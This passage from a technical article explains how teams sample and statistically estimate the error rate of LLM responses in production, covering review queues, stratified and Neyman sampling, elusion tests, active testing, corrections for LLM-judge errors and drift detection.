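The team can gradually replace the guessed weights with estimates based on the records from the last step. The recorded reading times show which kinds of response take longest to read. If engineers also note which failure modes they fixed, the team can estimate correctability from its own history. For example, fixing 15 of the last 20 retrieval problems but only 2 of 20 reasoning problems would suggest weights of 0.75 and 0.10.

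### From a verdict to a repair

An engineer learns little from a verdict of "wrong" without an explanation. AI Engineer gives an example from Anterior, where the system had to decide under a guideline whether an earlier brain scan was suspicious for multiple sclerosis. The system answered yes and cited a scan consistent with the disease. But the patient already had a confirmed diagnosis, and under this guideline "suspicious" meant that the diagnosis was still unconfirmed. The team can then test later versions of the system against a reference answer that contains the question, the right answer and the reviewer's explanation.

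Anterior's clinicians record the type of failure along with their verdict, while the evidence is still in front of them. Lovejoy divides the failures into three broad types: extracting the wrong facts from the medical record, reasoning wrongly about them, and misinterpreting the insurer's rules. The company then ranks the more specific failure modes by how many false approvals they cause, since approving unnecessary care is the error its customers most want to avoid. A product manager chooses a failure mode from the ranking and gives an engineer a target score and a set of cases, which in Lovejoy's example is 100 from the previous week.

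To collect 100 cases of one failure mode, the team has to lift the limit on that group temporarily. The limit helps the team discover a problem, but the engineer then needs many examples to check that a repair works.

Test sets made only of failures can also make a useless repair look successful. Suppose the system gets a certain kind of question wrong half the time, and the team collects 100 cases it got wrong, so the score on this set starts at 0 percent. If the engineer changes nothing and runs the system again, it will get about 50 right. Lovejoy's example of a target is raising the score on such a set from 0 or 10 percent to 50 percent, which this system would meet without any repair. The team should run the old version on the test set several times and compare the new version's score with those results.

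A fix can also break responses that used to be right. A new instruction to mention every refund condition may correct 50 replies a day but make 200 others longer and more confusing. Anterior tests proposed changes on the failures they target and on broader sets of cases, and the product manager weighs both results before releasing a change. Clinicians can propose some changes themselves, such as adding a medical scoring system that the model lacked. According to Lovejoy, a clinician can identify the missing knowledge and the change can go live on the same day the case arrives, if the tests support it.

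## How many errors remain among the responses nobody reads?

To estimate how many errors remain among the unread responses, the team has to use some of its reviews on the random slice, which is drawn regardless of trust score. Reading only the 250 most suspicious responses isn't enough, because they can look the same whether the other 9,750 contain 375 errors or 3,000. Reviewers usually find fewer errors in the random slice than in the same number of responses from the front of the queue, so the team has to decide how many reviews to use on the slice.

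### Blind spots that survive retraining

A ranker trained only on verdicts from its own queue has a similar problem. Suppose 100 responses a day misstate the delivery fee, and all get high trust scores because the judge model relies on the same wrong fee, so none reaches the queue. After a month, the team retrains the ranker on its 7,500 verdicts, which include none of the 3,000 misstated fees. The new ranker may rank the kinds of errors in those verdicts better, and queue precision may rise, but nothing in its training data would lower the scores of the delivery-fee responses.

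The ranker was retrained only on labels from low-trust responses, so using it on high-trust responses assumes that its signals relate to errors in the same way there. Labeling more responses from the queue can't test that assumption, because the queue contains only errors that the old ranker flagged.

A random slice of 50 responses a day, or 350 a week, has a 97 percent chance of including at least one misstated fee each week. In a month, the slice would include about 15. The team can add these to the training data but should give them more weight than responses from the queue, because each one represents many more responses in the log.

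### Weighting by the chance of being read

Let π_i be the chance that the team reads response i, and let y_i be 1 if the response is wrong and 0 if it is right. An unbiased estimate of the error rate is

(1/N) × Σ y_i / π_i,

where the sum covers only the responses the team read. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A response that had a 1 in 95 chance of selection counts as 95 responses. The method needs every response to have a known chance above zero. In a strictly sorted queue, the chance is 1 for the first 250 responses and 0 for the rest, so no weighting can repair the estimate.

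Suppose the 500 lowest-scoring responses are 46 percent wrong, which makes 230 errors. The other 9,500 then contain 270 errors, or about 2.8 percent. The team reads 150 random responses from the suspicious 500 and 100 from the trusted 9,500, so the weights are 500/150 = 3.33 and 9,500/100 = 95. If it finds 69 errors among the 150 and 3 among the 100, its estimate is

(69 × 3.33 + 3 × 95) / 10,000 = 5.15 percent.

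Without weights, the team would report an error rate of 72/250, or 28.8 percent. But the weighted estimate changes noticeably with a single error among the 100 trusted responses. With 2 errors instead of 3, it would be 4.2 percent, and with 4 it would be 6.1 percent.

### How to split 250 reads

Dividing the log into groups and drawing a random sample from each is called stratified sampling. If group h makes up a share W_h of the log, has an error rate p_h and gets n_h reads, the standard error of the estimate is

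√[ Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h ].

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors above and below the estimate.

| Reads among the suspicious 500 and the trusted 9,500 | Standard error, in percentage points | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 150 and 100 | 1.59 | 72 |
| About 12 and 238, in proportion to group size | 1.24 | 12 or 13 |
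| 34 and 216 | 1.16 | 22 |
| 250 from the whole log, without groups | 1.38 | 12 or 13 |
| 250 and 0 | No estimate | 115 |

The split of 34 and 216 comes from a rule by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. A group with error rate p_h has spread σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which is largest when half the responses are wrong. One more read in group h lowers the squared standard error by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h². At the best split this gain is the same in both groups, because otherwise moving a read to the group with the larger gain would improve the estimate. The number of reads n_h is therefore proportional to W_hσ_h, or group size times spread. This product is 500 × 0.498 = 249 for the suspicious group and 9,500 × 0.166 = 1,579 for the trusted group, so the suspicious group gets 250 × 249/1,828 = 34 reads.

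The suspicious responses have three times the spread of the trusted ones, but there are 19 times as many trusted responses. Most of the uncertainty about the error rate therefore comes from the trusted group, even though reading it turns up very few errors. The best way to divide the reading between the two groups depends on whether the goal is to measure the error rate or to find errors to fix.

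The conflict is milder for a team that reports its error rate once a week. After seven days, the split of 150 and 100 gives a standard error of 0.60 points, and reviewers find about 503 errors. With the Neyman split, the standard error is 0.44 points and they find about 152. Most teams would accept the slightly wider interval to find 350 more errors. A team that has to decide today whether to withdraw a new model may prefer the Neyman split.

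### The elusion test

Lawyers faced this question before people who run language models did. A company in a lawsuit may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for the relevant ones, and software ranks them so that people can read those most likely to be relevant. To check what the search missed, lawyers use an elusion test. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the test as a random sample of all documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. Elusion is the share of these unread documents that are relevant. In a log, it corresponds to the residual error rate, which is the share of unread responses that are wrong.

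In a US dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, reported by FindLaw, the unread pile held 590,706 documents. A sample of 2,397 contained two relevant ones. That rate implies about 490 missed documents in the whole pile, but because the sample contained only two, the 95 percent interval runs from about 60 to 1,780.

Samples of about this size are customary in the field. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the custom to a calculation that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence, and calls the fixation on that number odd. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which half the pile is relevant. In the running example, the residual error rate after a queue with 125 errors is only 3.8 percent, so about 355 random reads from the unread pile would give the same margin.

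If the sample contains no errors, the earlier formula for missing a rare failure mode gives an upper bound on the error rate. Setting (1 − p)^300 equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 0.00994, so a team that finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen responses can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. For other sample sizes with no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n. If the team finds one error in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent, and if it finds two, to about 2.1 percent.

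A bound of 1 percent allows up to 97 errors a day among 9,750 unread responses. The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss 30 percent, as observers did with rare targets in the visual-search experiments, it rises to 1.4 percent. Correct responses wrongly flagged as errors make the estimate too high, so a second person should reread whatever the first one flags.

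Elusion alone does not show how well the queue works. If 375 errors remain, error recall is 25 percent if the team found 125, and 80 percent if a larger budget let it find 1,500. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing only an elusion sample can lead a team to overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents people have already judged. Without that second sample, false flags in the queue, for example, count as errors found.

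*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents estimate recall only coarsely, with a margin of error several times larger than the one implied. Recall is estimated only from the errors in the sample, and 385 responses from the running example contain about 19 errors. If the queue caught a quarter of all errors, the margin of error for recall would be about 19 percentage points instead of five. With 2,400 responses, it would be about eight points instead of two.

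### Active testing

Neyman's rule divides reads between groups, while active testing can give every response its own chance of selection, based on how informative its label is likely to be. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) tried this on text-classification tasks, including sentiment and hate speech. A second model, called a surrogate, predicted the tested model's loss on each input. The surrogate needed less compute and had seen a few labelled examples in its prompt. Inputs with a higher predicted loss were more likely to go to a labeller.

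The plain average of labels chosen this way is biased, so the paper uses a weighted average known as LURE. If the team chooses M inputs from a pool of N, and the input chosen at step m had a probability q of selection at that step, its weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

If every remaining input was equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An input that was twice as likely to be picked gets a weight of about one half.

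Across four datasets, several versions of Llama 2 and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in estimation error compared with random sampling was 32 percent. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a model ten times its size. The quantity estimated was logarithmic loss, not the share of wrong answers. Logarithmic loss depends on the probability the model gave to the right label.

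Wrong labels caused one clear failure, in which the larger surrogate did poorly on a set of film-review sentences when the model under test was also the large one. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 sentences with the highest loss and found that 75 percent had the wrong label. Removing high-loss sentences from the pool fixed the problem. A review team could have the same problem, because a reviewer's mistake on a suspicious-looking response can have a large effect on the estimate.

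*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the LURE approach to models that write out their answers. One version chose questions by token probabilities and the other by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between resamples. Neither did better than uniform random sampling on any of four benchmarks.

The paper's own method goes back to groups. A smaller surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest go into four groups by semantic entropy. Neyman's rule needs the spread of each group, which nobody knows before labelling, so the method uses the surrogate's self-consistency instead. This is the share of its ten answers that match the most common one. If p_h is the average self-consistency in group h and N_h is the group's size, the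 number of labels is proportional to

N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75).

The constant 0.75 keeps groups with near-perfect agreement from getting almost no labels, which is useful for logs because those groups would contain the confident errors. It also makes the division of labels more nearly proportional to group size. If the surrogate gave the true spreads in the running example, the team would read 17 suspicious responses and 233 trusted ones, and the estimate would have a standard error of 1.20 points.

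At equal precision, the method needed 15 to 28 percent fewer labels than uniform sampling, and 22.9 percent fewer on average. In a more detailed test on one benchmark, dividing the responses into groups and reading from each in proportion to its size reduced the squared error to 91.4 percent of that of uniform sampling, and the full method reduced it to 83.7 percent. Small differences here may be due to chance, since at 100 labels the method scored better than an "oracle" that was given the true spreads and should have done best.

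Liu et al. and Berrada et al. disagree about whether individual weights help, but their tests differed. Berrada et al.'s models chose among a few labels, while Liu et al.'s wrote free text from which software extracted a final answer. The LURE versions that failed were also the 2026 paper's own adaptations. Both methods' estimates are correct on average, so the disagreement is about how much they vary from one sample to the next.

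Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate assigns low risk to a question that the model under test gets wrong. Suppose a team selects responses in proportion to their estimated risk, which averages 5 percent, and its first pick is a confident error with an estimated risk of 0.1 percent. That response was fifty times less likely to be picked than in a uniform draw, so its weight is about 49. In a sample of 250, this one error adds almost 20 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Under the split of 34 and 216, an error among the trusted responses adds 0.44 points.

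A production log resembles the 2026 setting more than the 2025 one, which is a reason to use groups rather than individual weights. A team that prefers individual weights can keep every weight below 2 by making each pick uniformly at random with probability one half and by risk otherwise. Neither paper tested open-ended replies that people have to grade. Liu and colleagues say these remain difficult because grading errors can hide errors in the estimate.

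### Correcting a judge's error rate

A judge model can read all 10,000 responses, but the number it flags is a poor estimate of the number that are wrong. The judge from the earlier example catches 80 percent of wrong responses and wrongly flags 10 percent of right ones, so if 5 percent of the responses are wrong, it flags 13.5 percent. A small random sample labelled by people can correct the estimate.

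Suppose people label 250 random responses and find 15 wrong. The LLM judge flags 12 of those 15 and 28 of the 235 correct ones, 40 in all. It also flags 1,310 of the 9,750 responses nobody labelled, or 13.4 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining counts like these to estimate an error rate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, works backwards from the judge's mistakes. If f is the share it flags, c the share of wrong responses it catches and a the share of right ones it wrongly flags, the error rate is

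(f − a) / (c − a) = (0.134 − 0.119) / (0.80 − 0.119) = 2.2 percent.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead subtracts the judge's average overcount in the labelled sample. The judge flagged 40 responses in that sample and 15 were wrong, so it overcounted by 10 percentage points and the estimate is 13.4 − 10.0 = 3.4 percent.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the people's own figure and adjusts it only partly:

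6.0 + λ × (13.4 − 16.0).

The judge flagged 16.0 percent of the labelled sample but 13.4 percent of the rest, so the sample probably had a higher error rate than the rest. The factor λ sets how much to adjust the estimate for this difference. For this judge the best value is 0.28, which gives an estimated error rate of 5.3 percent.

| Method | Estimate from this sample | Standard error over many samples |
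|---|---|---|
| 250 random reads, no judge | 6.0 percent | 1.38 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.2 percent | 2.8 points |
| PPI | 3.4 percent | 2.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 5.3 percent | 1.24 points |

The standard errors come from Chen and colleagues' formulas. Two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge's false flags outnumber the real errors and a sample of 250 is too small to measure them accurately. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always beats Rogan–Gladen in large samples under their assumptions, and that PPI++ with the best λ uses yes-or-no verdicts as efficiently as possible. Here, PPI++ does about as well as dividing the reads between the suspicious and trusted groups in proportion to their size.

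Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as an effective sample size. If people label n of N responses, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and theirs, the labels are worth about

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

random reads without a judge. For this judge ρ² is 0.20, so 250 reads count as about 310. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge was worth the trouble from a ρ² of about 0.4, at which 250 reads would count as 410. Below 0.2 it was too poor to use. The people's labels have to come from a random draw, and the team must not use the same responses to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is on the rest of the log.

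The Rogan–Gladen correction improves on human reads alone only if the judge is very accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the condition for a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong responses. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, the judge must be correct about 96 percent of the time. The best judge in the earlier test of narrow criteria on research reports reached 94.7 percent. None of the seven judges the paper tested on people's preferences between chatbots met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

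Results on real ratings are also modest. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested whether adding judge scores to a small set of workers' ratings could reduce the number of ratings needed, and found that the reduction was limited. It also found that a constant, fitted to the ratings without any judge, corrected the overall acceptance rate about as well as a calibrated judge did. A corrected average that matches the human one is therefore no evidence that the judge can distinguish good responses from bad ones.

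### When the labels are old

If a team reuses one labeled sample for months, PPI becomes biased when the error rate changes, while Rogan–Gladen can stay accurate. Suppose the error rate rises from 5 to 10 percent while the judge still catches 80 percent of wrong responses and wrongly flags 10 percent of right ones. The judge now flags 17 percent of the log. PPI with the old labels subtracts the old overcount of 8.5 points and reports 8.5 percent. Rogan–Gladen gives (17 − 10)/(80 − 10), the correct 10 percent. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its larger standard error. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also found Rogan–Gladen less biased when the share of positive labels differed between the calibration set and the test data. Its average bias stayed below 0.007, while the paper's own method, which calibrates continuous scores, was off by up to 0.14. The paper's method did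 need fewer labels when the two sets matched.

But this advantage disappears if the judge's accuracy changes. Upgrading the answering model can cause this, because judges often miss more of a stronger model's errors. If the judge now catches 50 percent of errors instead of 80, and the true error rate is still 5 percent, it flags 12 percent of the log. Rogan–Gladen with the old figures then gives 2.9 percent, and the team would wrongly conclude that the error rate had fallen.

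*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind. Fiedler scored each judge by adding the share of right answers it accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects, then subtracting 1, so a judge that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison of two models, corrections that shared one calibration set favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately for each model. A random slice already does this, because it supplies fresh labels for whatever model is running.

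### Changes that show up in the random slice

Regularly reading a random sample of responses also shows when the system gets worse. Suppose the team reads 50 random responses a day, has long measured an error rate of 5 percent, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a rise, it needs to read about the following number of responses.

| New error rate | Random reads | Days at 50 a day |
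|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 150 | 3 |
| 8 percent | 383 | 8 |
| 6 percent | 3,119 | 62 |

The random sample will reveal a serious failure within days, but a small decline in accuracy can go unnoticed for two months. If the team checks once a week, it should also expect two or three false alarms a year. After a planned model update, the team can spend most of its reading time on randomly chosen responses for a few days. It would then need only a day and a half to detect a rise in the error rate to 8 percent.

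When the error rate rises, the team can compare kinds of request to find the cause. Suppose 10 percent of requests concern insurance claims and have an error rate of 14 percent, while the rest have an error rate of 4 percent. The overall rate is 5 percent. If claims grow to 30 percent of requests, the overall rate rises to 7 percent, even though the system handles each kind as well as before. Software can count the kinds of request in the whole log, so the team can check this explanation without reading many responses. If the mix is unchanged and errors have increased within each kind, the cause is more likely a change to the model, a prompt or a document.

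A judge's scores can also change while the responses stay the same, because a different model is doing the judging (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that models behind a provider's interface can change with updates, sometimes without notice. To detect this, a team can keep a few hundred old responses and have the judge score them again every week. Because the responses are fixed, a shift in their average score beyond the usual variation between runs points to a change in the judge.

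The slice also helps explain a fall in queue precision. The error rate in the slice falls too if the system is making fewer errors, but holds steady or rises if the ranker has stopped detecting them. A slower check is to use the trust scores of the errors in the slice to count how many would have reached the queue. Reading 50 responses a day yields about 75 errors a month. If 30 of those would have reached the queue in one month and only 15 in the next, the ranker probably needs new training data.
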